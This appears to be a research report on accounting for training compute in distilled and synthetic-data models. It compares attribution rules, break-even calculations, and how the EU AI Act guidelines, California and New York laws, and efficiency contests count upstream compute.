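The like-for-like step is the easiest to dispute, because counting only direct compute for both models also treats them alike. But that rule lets a developer lower a model's compute count without changing how it was trained. Suppose a developer stops a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP when it is 99% complete, saves the weights, and calls the remaining 1% a new run. The finished model's direct compute is then only 10²² FLOP, which looks like a hundredfold gain in efficiency.

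In distillation, a teacher model has already trained on a large body of text, and the student learns from the teacher's outputs instead of training on as much text itself. Some of the student's compute saving may be a real gain in efficiency, because the teacher's probabilities carry more information than the text alone. Finding out how much requires counting the compute used in both training runs.

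### Compute that somebody has already spent

A developer deciding what to do next should ignore the teacher's compute, because it has already been used whether or not a student learns from it. That isn't a reason to leave it out of a study of algorithmic progress. Such a study covers finished models, so the student's own training compute has also already been used, and excluding compute on those grounds would make every total zero.

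Whether the teacher's compute has already been spent also depends on who is asking and when. A company deciding whether to train a large model in order to distil it can still avoid that compute, but by the time somebody downloads the weights a year later, it has been spent. Scoring new text with the teacher always takes more compute, even when the teacher is already trained.

The objection also assumes that the developer can use the teacher. Epoch AI points out that leading companies could keep their strongest models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers. A developer without access gains nothing from the compute that went into those models, and would have to train its own teacher or do without one.

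### Where the chain of models ends

Teacher models can have teachers of their own, so a full count of upstream compute might never end. DeepSeek's models seem to be the worst case, because V3 learned from R1, which was itself built from V3.

DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, so pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on 1.5 million examples to produce V3. The reasoning examples came from specialist models trained partly on answers from "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model". Most other examples, such as creative writing, came from V2.5, and people checked them.

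*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how R1 in turn relied on V3. The released R1 also starts from V3-Base, and its training data includes part of V3's fine-tuning set. V3 also compared pairs of answers, four times per pair, and DeepSeek used 66,000 of these pairs to train a model that scores helpfulness during reinforcement learning.

Suppose an analyst adds each model's full total to the other's. If V and R are the totals for V3 and R1, and v and r are the compute of their own runs, then

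V = v + R and R = r + V

Substituting the second equation into the first gives V = v + r + V, which no finite number satisfies.

However, the loop between V3 and R1 exists only because DeepSeek used the name R1 for more than one model. The internal R1 came before the finished V3, and the released R1 came after it. No training run can depend on a later one, so an analyst who traces upstream compute by dated training run, rather than by model name, will always reach a first run.

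The analyst should also count each run only once. If the internal R1 started from V3-Base, which DeepSeek doesn't specify, then V3-Base was the starting checkpoint for three models: the released R1, the V3 that judged the answers, and the internal R1. Counting its pretraining once for each model would give about 10²⁵ FLOP, three times what DeepSeek used for pretraining.

V3's role as a judge also shows why counting every ancestor's compute in full can be misleading. If each judgement took 2,000 tokens, judging 66,000 pairs four times took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of V3's pretraining compute. The true figure is higher because DeepSeek also judged pairs that it then discarded for having similar scores. If R1 had started from a different checkpoint, a full count would still have added all 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of V3's pretraining, for judging that another model, or people, could have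 done.

How far back it is worth going depends on how fast training runs grow. If each generation has one parent and takes g times as much compute as its parent, then a model that took C FLOP has a total, with all its ancestors, of

C × (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + …) = C × g ÷ (g − 1)

If compute grows fourfold each generation, all the ancestors together add a third of the newest run's compute. If it doubles, they add as much as the newest run. For a small distilled student, the sum should start with its teacher, which is usually the largest run in the chain. This calculation fails when runs stop growing, because each generation then adds as much as the one before. For example, the larger of Alibaba's two Qwen3 teachers took less compute than Qwen2.5-72B.

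A workable rule is to stop tracing upstream models when the remaining ones would change the total by less than the uncertainty in the estimate, which is a factor of three even for Epoch AI's best figures. Some upstream models will still be impossible to trace. DeepSeek found that some web pages in V3-Base's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Outsiders cannot tell which models wrote them or how much V3-Base learned from them. An analyst could count only models that a developer used on purpose, but the student benefits from the text whether or not the developer meant to include it.

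### Human effort outside the total

Nobody counts the effort of writing Wikipedia toward a language model's training compute, so it can seem inconsistent to count the compute another model used to write training text.

A full count of upstream compute leaves out human work. That is consistent for a measure of compute, but it becomes a problem when somebody treats the total as a measure of everything a model required. For DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data, a full count includes the compute V2.5 used to write answers but not the time people spent checking them. If DeepSeek replaced those people with a model, the total would go up even if the whole process became cheaper.

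Leaving out the work that went into ordinary web text has little effect on comparisons between old and new models, since both learn from writing that people produced for other reasons. Omitting paid expert work does skew the comparison, because developers now buy much more of it. Spending on this work is large compared with the price of a training run. DeepSeek values the chip time for V3 at $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million hours at $2 each. Surge AI, a labelling company, has yearly revenue of about $1 billion, enough to pay for about 180 such runs.

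Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data might explain most of the fall in training compute. If so, part of the measured gain reflects work that developers paid people to do. Converting that work into FLOP would require an arbitrary exchange rate, so it makes more sense to report it separately, in hours or dollars.

### The dispute over distilled models

In 2025, two groups of researchers disagreed about whether a study of algorithmic progress should include distilled models. Ho and colleagues left them out of their main analysis because they wanted to know how a model's capability depends on the compute of its final training run, especially for the most capable models. A distilled model obscures that relationship, since some of its capability comes from compute used outside that run.

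One use of their result helps explain their reason. On their scale, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, and they estimate that better methods and data would still add about 0.3 units a year if training compute stopped growing. That estimate should include only gains that don't depend on larger training runs. If a student model improves because its teacher used ten times more compute, that source of improvement would end once teachers stopped growing, so counting it could make the estimate too high.

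Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the exclusion unprincipled in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He argues that developers will by default use existing models to write synthetic data, supply probabilities for distillation, and even do research and engineering, so an estimate of how quickly others can match a leading model should include this help. He accepts that this depends on access to those models, which companies sometimes refuse.

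Calling it "unprincipled" to leave out distilled models seems too strong, because leaving them out suits questions about the frontier, though not about catching up. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the study by Ho and colleagues, largely agrees. In a discussion of Scher's estimate, he wrote that a threefold gain per year is too low for catch-up progress. He also noted that the older estimates from pretraining are biased downwards for this purpose, because they ignore distillation and later stages of training.

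If governments banned training runs larger than any so far, Scher's rate would indicate how quickly developers with less compute could approach the best existing models, but not whether anyone could surpass them. Even that rate might not last, because Scher measured it while teachers were improving, and students of a fixed teacher gain less as they approach its level.

Both approaches have gaps. Scher counts distilled models at their direct compute, which is right only if the developer doesn't have to produce the teacher's outputs. A developer who does needs compute for that too, so a catch-up estimate should include it. If existing models also do part of the research, the estimate should include the compute for running them as well. Ho and colleagues can exclude only the distilled models they know about.

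### Matching the boundary to the question

| Question | Compute to include |
|---|---|
| What must a latecomer spend to match an existing model? | The student's training, the use of the teacher, and the training of any model the latecomer cannot obtain |
| How much have methods improved at the frontier? | Everything a developer must buy from a fixed budget, including a new teacher |
| How much compute did developers use altogether? | Every run once, including experiments and failed runs |

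The compute used to train a teacher counts for a latecomer only if nobody will share the teacher. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with one-sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of how it was trained, so it contributed at most a factor of six. Very small students lose much of the teacher's ability. DeepSeek-R1 scores 79.8% on the AIME, while a 1.5-billion-parameter student distilled from it scores 28.9%.

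A latecomer's own FLOP count can miss the use of the teacher entirely. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax, among others, of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way. Assuming the teacher used 100 billion parameters on each token, generating that text took 2 × 10²² FLOP. Anthropic's computers did that work, and a customer would see only a bill. The latecomer's count also leaves out experiments. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and its competitor Zhipu AI use far more compute on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can copy ideas from the leaders.

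A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, so it has to train any better teacher itself, using the same compute budget as for the student. *Distillation Scaling Laws* found no gain from training a teacher for a single student when the teacher's compute is counted. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models, which is a rough way to account for teacher compute without knowing how much each teacher took.

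Most technical reports don't include enough information to calculate the total compute developers used. DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip-hours for V3 include 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text it can read, and 5,000 for everything after that. DeepSeek says the total excludes earlier research and trial runs, and the breakdown has no separate entry for training the internal R1.

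### Dividing a shared teacher

Adding a teacher's full compute to every student causes double counting. Alibaba distilled six smaller Qwen3 models, and the largest teacher took about 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Counting all of it for each student would add 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the models' combined compute, although Alibaba trained the teacher only once. This matters when somebody adds up the compute of a company or a country, but not when an analyst compares one student with one older model.

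The teacher's compute can be divided in several ways. Suppose a developer trains the 10-billion-parameter teacher from the earlier distillation example, using 12 × 10²¹ FLOP. The teacher scores 100 billion tokens for student A and 300 billion for student B. The developer also releases it as a product, and it processes 600 billion tokens for the public. Scoring takes 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for A and 6 × 10²¹ for B, so training and scoring together take 20 × 10²¹. The table shows how this total can be divided, in units of 10²¹ FLOP. It excludes the compute for serving the public and for training the students, except that the last column adds the 0.6 × 10²¹ FLOP used to train A.

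| Rule | Student A | Student B | Teacher as a product | Sum | A's total ÷ direct compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Scoring only | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 | 4.3 |
| Equal shares | 6 | 10 | 4 | 20 | 11 |
| Shares by tokens served | 3.2 | 9.6 | 7.2 | 20 | 6.3 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 20 | 6 |
| Full cost | 14 | 18 | 12 | 44 | 24 |

Four of the rules give totals that match the compute the developer used. Counting none of the teacher's compute toward the students leaves out the scoring, and counting all of it toward each student counts the teacher's training three times. The scoring-only rule gives the right total only if the data lists the teacher as a separate model. If the developer keeps the teacher secret, the total is 12 × 10²¹ FLOP too low.

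Equal shares are simple, but they change whenever somebody new uses the teacher. If ten more students learn from it next year, student A's share of its training falls from 4 × 10²¹ to 0.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. A then looks more efficient, although nothing about it has changed. The rule would also make recent progress look slower, because newer teachers have been available for less time and so have fewer students to share their compute. A developer could keep the shares fixed by estimating the number of uses at release and never revising the estimate, much as accountants spread the price of a machine over its expected life. The shares would then add up to the teacher's training compute only if the estimate turned out to be right.

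Dividing by tokens served reflects how much each user relied on the teacher, but it requires records that outsiders rarely see. Nobody can collect them for an open model that thousands of people run on their own computers. For a popular product, the students' shares are close to zero. If the public used 100 trillion tokens instead of 600 billion, student A would be assigned about 0.1% of the teacher's training compute, which is practically the same as counting only the compute for scoring.

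Shapley values, which Erdil and Besiroglu used to split progress in image recognition, can also account for how much teacher training each user needed. Suppose student A would have done equally well with a teacher that took 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, and student B with one that took 6 × 10²¹. Only the product needs the full 12 × 10²¹. The calculation adds the three users one at a time and assigns each the extra teacher training required when it is added. If A comes first, then B, then the product, their shares are 3, 3 and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the product comes first, its share is 12 and the others get zero. Averaging over all six possible orders gives 1 for A, 2.5 for B and 8.5 for the product. The table adds the scoring to these shares.

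Dividing a teacher's compute by Shapley values is probably fairest, because it doesn't assign a student any of the extra compute for a teacher larger than that student needed. It is also the hardest division to calculate, because an analyst has to know how well each student would have done with smaller teachers, and developers rarely run that experiment. If every student needs the same teacher, Shapley values give equal shares.

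For most published models, the practical choice is between scoring only and full cost. Lambert and Luccioni recommend that developers report the student's training separately from the whole process, and say how often they expect to reuse the teacher's outputs. They also want developers to publish stored outputs along with the energy used to produce them. With those figures, readers could apply whichever rule suits their question.

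### How many students justify a teacher

A teacher that isn't worth training for one student may be worth training for many. Let T be the compute for training the teacher and O the compute for bringing one student to a given score by ordinary training. With a teacher, the student's own training takes S and scoring takes R. Then K students take K × O without the teacher and T + K × (S + R) with it. The two are equal when

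K = T ÷ (O − S − R)

The part in brackets is the compute saved per student. If it is zero or negative, distillation uses at least as much compute as ordinary training even if the teacher's compute isn't counted, and no number of students will offset the compute used to train the teacher.

For student A, S is 0.6, R is 2 and T is 12, again in units of 10²¹ FLOP. Distillation can therefore save compute only if ordinary training to the same score would take more than 2.6. If the developer stores the teacher's scores and trains all the students on the same text, scoring happens only once and the formula becomes (T + R) ÷ (O − S).

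| Ordinary training for the same score (10²¹ FLOP) | Students needed, scoring repeated for each | Students needed, scores stored and shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | No number is enough | 24 |
| 3 | 30 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |

Storing the scores matters most when the teacher is much larger than its students, because scoring then takes more compute than training the students. In the top row, distillation is worthwhile only if the scores are stored.

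In the two examples from *Distillation Scaling Laws*, the smaller student saved about a quarter of the compute of ordinary training, and the larger one saved about half. If the teacher took ten times as much compute as one ordinary run, it would take 40 students like the smaller one, or 20 like the larger one, for the savings to equal the teacher's compute. Few developers train that many models of one size. But a developer who wants the teacher as a product anyway can count its compute as zero, in which case distilling even one student saves compute.

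Lambert and Luccioni apply the same kind of formula to measured electricity. The one-time energy use comes from producing the teacher's outputs, which took 11.0 kWh for stored probabilities or 10.6 kWh for written answers. Students that learned from these outputs stopped improving sooner than ordinarily trained ones, so their own training used less energy. The table gives break-even numbers recalculated from the energy Lambert and Luccioni measured at each stage.

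| Student | Ordinary training (kWh) | Training on stored probabilities (kWh) | Break-even | Training on written answers (kWh) | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.30 | 5.20 | 10 | 5.35 | 11.2 |
| 7 billion | 18.45 | 16.35 | 5.2 | 16.60 | 5.7 |
| 13 billion | 33.15 | 30.05 | 3.5 | 28.65 | 2.4 |

Lambert and Luccioni print 23 where the last entry has 2.4. They probably left out a decimal point, since their own measurements give the lower number. The lower number also fits their conclusion that larger students reach break-even sooner.

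Only the top row compares students of about equal quality. For the two larger sizes, ordinary training might have reached the distilled students' lower scores with less energy than the table shows, so the true break-even numbers could be much higher, or might not exist. The calculation also leaves out the energy used to pretrain the teacher. For the 7-billion-parameter student with stored probabilities, each megawatt-hour of that energy counted would add about 480 students to the break-even number.

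## What do existing laws and contests count?

Governments faced the problem of upstream compute when they began using training compute to decide which AI models need oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk (possible large-scale harm across the EU) if its "cumulative" training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

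Compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The Act doesn't define "cumulative", though its preamble gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what to include. It doesn't mention teacher models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what the term covers. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

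### Rules compared

The table compares the guidelines with three other sets of rules. Erben and colleagues wrote an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and the Commission didn't adopt all of their advice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* gives the view of an association of large AI developers. In early 2025 the brief was apparently the only public set of guidelines on counting compute. California's SB 53, a law on the largest models, has its own short definition.

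| Upstream compute | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | No | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Scoring by the teacher | Yes, under the general rule | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Private synthetic data | Yes, including discarded text | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Public synthetic data | No | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
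| Starting checkpoint | Yes | Yes | Yes, by implication | Yes |
| Failed experiments | No | No | No | Not mentioned |

All four count the checkpoint a model starts from, and none clearly counts the training of a teacher. They differ most on whether to count the compute used to run other models to score or write text.

### The Commission's two totals

The European Commission defines training compute in two ways. Under the first, developers count only direct compute to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The indicative threshold is 10²³ FLOP for models that generate language or turn text into images or video. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a draft for public comment, had proposed 10²². The Commission raised the threshold after deciding that several of the small models used to set the lower one were academic projects that the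 Act wasn't meant to cover.

One of the models behind the final figure has 600 million parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens. The Commission doesn't name it, but the numbers match Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, which learned partly from much larger teacher models. The Commission puts the model's training compute at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens, which excludes the compute used by the teachers.

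The wider, cumulative total applies only to the systemic-risk threshold. As a general rule, developers should include "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". If they train on synthetic data that isn't public, they count the forward passes that produced it, including those for text they discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 counts the compute for all 100, because all of them were needed to find the best 10.

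The exemptions include "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation" (parents are called teachers in this report). They also cover the training of reward models, which grade answers during reinforcement learning, and experiments that helped only by informing the researchers. Scoring by a teacher isn't on the list. The general rule seems to include it because it contributes to the student's capabilities, although the guidelines don't state this directly.

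The rules for checkpoints are much stricter. A developer who starts from existing weights has to count the compute used to train them. The Commission also treats everything a developer does to its own model after a large pretraining run as part of the same model, so the trick described earlier, stopping a run at 99% and calling the rest a new run, wouldn't lower the total.

The Commission generally regards a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the Qwen2.5-32B checkpoint behind s1, a third is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over 100,000 times what the s1 run used. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. The Commission expects few modifications to be large enough at present. Checkpoint compute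 counts toward the model's total, but responsibility usually stays with the company that trained the checkpoint.

### A test for doubtful cases

Erben and colleagues proposed a test that was meant to still apply to new training methods. It counts an operation's compute if the operation either changes the weights of the finished model, as pretraining and fine-tuning do, or produces "model-specific inputs that depend on the current model state", as AlphaGo Zero's self-play does. Producing text that could equally well train another model does neither, so that compute is not counted.

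A harder case is the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 405B, which learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Several models answered a set of prompts, and another model graded the answers. A frozen copy of Tülu then calculated how likely it was to give each answer in a pair. The model being trained made the same calculation, and the difference between the two sets of probabilities determined how it was updated.

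Erben and colleagues exclude the compute used to produce the prompts, answers and grades, because these could help train any model. They include the compute for the frozen copy's probabilities, which are useless for any other model, even if the developer calculated and stored them beforehand. The copy's calculations and the training together took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP used for the original model.

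They apply the same reasoning to a teacher. They count distillation from a teacher's probabilities, but if the teacher is frozen and only runs forward, "only that inference compute should count". An annex excludes the training of auxiliary models used to generate data. The test therefore adds the compute used to run the teacher to the student's total, but leaves out the teacher's pretraining. The exception is when two models train against each other, in which case the training of both counts.

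Distillation fits this scheme a little awkwardly. If a teacher scores a fixed collection of text, its probabilities don't depend on the student, so a developer can store them and use them for ten students. The second question, as worded, should exclude them. On-policy distillation fits the test much better, because the teacher scores text the student has just written. Erben and colleagues seem aware of the difficulty, since they list distillation among the problems that need separate treatment.

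They leave out the training of auxiliary models because, they argue, even with full records nobody could reliably say how much of such a model's training compute had contributed to better data for the model that used it. This is a fair objection to dividing up a teacher's compute according to its contribution, but a weaker one to reporting that compute as a separate figure, which requires no such division.

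They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together take less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. That threshold is close to the error in the estimates themselves. Across 23 models, estimates based on chip time differed from those based on parameters and tokens by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates and take their geometric mean. The Commission accepts either method, as long as the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%.

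### Loopholes and replies

Leaving out teacher training creates the largest loophole. A company could train a very large model, keep it private, and release only student models below the threshold. In an early example cited by Epoch AI, the small language model DistilBERT was trained with about 3% of the compute used to train its teacher and kept 97% of the teacher's performance.

The European Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, but it can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach, whatever its compute. A teacher that is kept private may still be covered by the law, because the Commission treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service. A teacher used only to train a commercial model might qualify, though the guidelines don't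 discuss that case. Erben and colleagues add that regulators could compare benchmark scores with declared compute and investigate models that score suspiciously well for their compute. Distilled students are the kind of model this check would flag.

The guidelines also count compute very differently depending on whether a developer reuses a large model's weights or only its outputs. NVIDIA's Minitron 8B starts from its parent's pruned weights, so the Commission's rule would include the parent's pretraining, for a total of about 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If NVIDIA had started from random weights and used the parent only as a teacher, the total would have been 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a hundred times less. The model would have been much worse after so little training, so the lower total wouldn't be pure evasion. But a developer just above the threshold would have a reason to train on a model's outputs instead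 of starting from its weights.

A developer can also lower its model's cumulative compute total by publishing its synthetic training data, because the Commission exempts public synthetic data. If NVIDIA had kept its Nemotron-CC dataset private instead of releasing it, the compute used to rewrite the text would have added 15% to the total for its 15-trillion-token model. The Commission's reason for the exemption is that developers may be unable to tell public synthetic data apart from other public text. That makes sense for a company that downloads a dataset, but the exemption also covers the company that made it.

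Under Erben and colleagues' rule, a developer can exclude the teacher's compute without publishing the data, by having the teacher write text instead of supplying probabilities. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pretraining the model. The Commission would count that compute if the data stayed private, but Erben and colleagues would not. They want to treat a company that generates its own data the same as one that buys it, and they point out that auditors can't easily tell which text in a dataset came from a model, or which model wrote it. They acknowledge that the Act's preamble supports counting this compute.

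Combining several trained models into one creates another gap. Suppose ten models each took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. For some such combinations, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, 10²⁵ FLOP, instead of the sum, 10²⁶. They concede that a developer could hide compute this way but see no evidence that anybody does.

The Frontier Model Forum leaves the most room for interpretation, mainly because it doesn't mention teachers or synthetic data. Its members would define a model as something "trained (at least partially) end-to-end", which includes separately trained parts that a developer joins and trains further. A teacher doesn't become part of the student in this way. But the Forum excludes discarded versions of a model because information from them isn't explicitly included in the final one. A teacher's information does end up in the student, so the same reasoning would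 support counting at least some of the teacher's compute.

### California and New York

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, set the first American compute threshold. According to Epoch AI, developers usually counted pretraining and post-training compute under that order but left out compute used for synthetic data.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes "the original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The definition doesn't address compute used to train a teacher model, score text or generate data. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so a small company could pass the compute threshold and still avoid most of those duties.

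New York's RAISE Act addressed distillation more directly. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million, without requiring anyone to add the teacher's FLOP to the student's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely, so the final definition may differ from the June one.

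The June version avoids the question of how to divide a teacher's compute. It would also have been hard to apply to developers who don't disclose their teachers or don't know they had one.

### Contests that fix the boundary in advance

Regulators have to apply a rule to models that companies have already designed for other purposes, whereas the organisers of an efficiency contest can set the rule first and reject entries that break it.

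In the Cramming challenge, which Jonas Geiping and Tom Goldstein set in 2022, entrants train the best language model they can in one day on a single graphics chip. Everyone starts from random weights, and "existing pretrained models cannot be included in any part of the pipeline". That rules out checkpoints, teachers, synthetic text and filters based on a trained model, such as FineWeb-Edu's. Downloading and preparing raw text doesn't count toward the 24 hours, but the preparation can't include training a network to represent words.

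BabyLM, a yearly contest inspired by how little language children hear, limits data instead of compute. In its main tracks, a model may learn from at most 100 million words, or 10 million in the smaller version. Entrants can use auxiliary models, but the words those models learned from count toward the same limit. For example, an entrant could train a teacher on half the words, have it generate more text, and train a student on all the original and generated text, as long as neither model uses outside text. Counting the teacher's training data closes a gap that regulators leave open. The 2025 contest also limited how many times a model could go through its data, because earlier winners had tended to train for a very long time.

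That year the organisers added a track in which student models may interact with a large outside model. The outside model's training isn't counted, but entrants can't show the student that model's internal probabilities, and any text it writes for the student counts towards the student's word limit. Results from this track measure how well a student learns when a capable teacher is available, and shouldn't be compared directly with results from the other tracks.

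MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark for chips and software, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed quality. Training a model like GPT-3 from scratch would take too long, so in several of its largest tests all entrants start from the same checkpoint. One test continues the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and another fine-tunes Llama 2 70B. Leaving out the compute used to make the checkpoint is fair here because the benchmark compares computer systems and every entrant receives the same checkpoint. But this means a faster time does not measure a fall in the total compute needed to produce the finished model. If the checkpoint took 99 times as much compute as the timed part, halving the arithmetic in the timed part reduces the total by only 0.5%.

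The NanoGPT speedrun similarly fixes the dataset. These contests produce cleaner trends than published models do because the boundary stays the same from one record to the next. But they cover small models or short pieces of training, and strict rules exclude the methods developers now use most.

### One model under different rules

Suppose a company downloads an open checkpoint with 100 billion parameters that somebody else pretrained on 5 trillion tokens. The company trains it on another 10 trillion tokens, with a private 400-billion-parameter teacher scoring every token. The company pretrained this teacher itself on 20 trillion tokens. The teacher also generated 2 trillion tokens of private training text, and the company kept half. Another 2 trillion tokens come from a public dataset that a 70-billion-parameter model generated.

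| Source of compute | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 6 × 100 billion × 5 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Student's further training | 6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Teacher's scoring | 2 × 400 billion × 10 trillion | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| Private synthetic text | 2 × 400 billion × 2 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Public synthetic text | 2 × 70 billion × 2 trillion | 0.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Teacher's pretraining | 6 × 400 billion × 20 trillion | 48 × 10²⁴ |

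The totals below assume that compute a rule doesn't mention is left out.

| Rule | Total FLOP | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct compute only | 6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | 9 × 10²⁴ | No |
| California | 9 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Erben and colleagues | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| European Commission | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Everything | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The highest total is eleven times the lowest. Even on the full count, the model wouldn't reach California's own threshold of 10²⁶. The company's further training took twice as much compute as the checkpoint, far above the EU's one-third threshold, so in the EU the company would be the provider of the new model and couldn't leave responsibility with the checkpoint's developer.

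Most of the gap between the lower and middle rows comes from scoring. If the Commission did not count scoring, the total would be 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close enough to the threshold that the permitted 30% error could put the estimate on either side. If the company published the teacher's text and stored scores, and the Commission accepted both as public synthetic data, the same model's total would drop to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the presumption of systemic risk would no longer apply.

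Training the teacher took 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the teacher would exceed the EU threshold by itself if the company put it on the market. Regulators who know about the teacher have less need to add its compute to the student's. The student would be ineligible for Cramming and for BabyLM's main tracks.

### Which rules suit a measure of progress

Several of these conventions would improve studies of algorithmic progress. Analysts could count discarded samples, because a dataset made by keeping the best tenth of a model's answers requires generating ten times as many answers as it contains. They could also include the compute used to train any starting weights, count a teacher's scoring separately from its training, and, like the contests, decide what counts before looking at the results. Estimating compute in two ways, as Erben and colleagues do, would expose some of the large errors that can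 create a false efficiency record.

Other rules make sense only for regulation. Whether a dataset is public doesn't affect how much compute it took to make. The one-third rule assigns legal duties and doesn't measure how much a checkpoint contributed. The exemption for teacher training is acceptable in a law because regulators can examine the teacher separately or designate the student for its capabilities. Analysts plotting a trend have no such correction, so if they followed the Commission's rule while developers moved to ever larger teachers, they would count part of the growth in teacher compute as better methods.

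The guidelines also don't divide shared compute among models. If one private dataset is used to train five models, each model's total apparently has to include all the compute used to generate the dataset. This isn't a problem when a regulator checks each model against a threshold, but adding the five totals together would count the dataset's compute five times.

To know how fast a threshold is becoming outdated, however, a regulator needs a rate of progress measured under the threshold's own rules. Suppose the law leaves out most upstream compute, and the direct compute needed for a given capability falls 16-fold in a year, Scher's median estimate. A capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP would then take about 6 × 10²³ a year later, and models that had it would be well below the threshold. It wouldn't matter to that regulator that much of the reduction came from teachers. The drop would be smaller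 under the EU's rules, because the Commission's total includes private synthetic data and seems to include scoring.

How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. Erben and colleagues would use the threshold to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models at any time, and they recommend raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP because 10²⁵ already captures too many. Regulators can tie such a threshold to the largest current training runs without estimating algorithmic progress. To catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, they would need that estimate, and would have to lower the threshold as student models reached the ability with less compute of their own.
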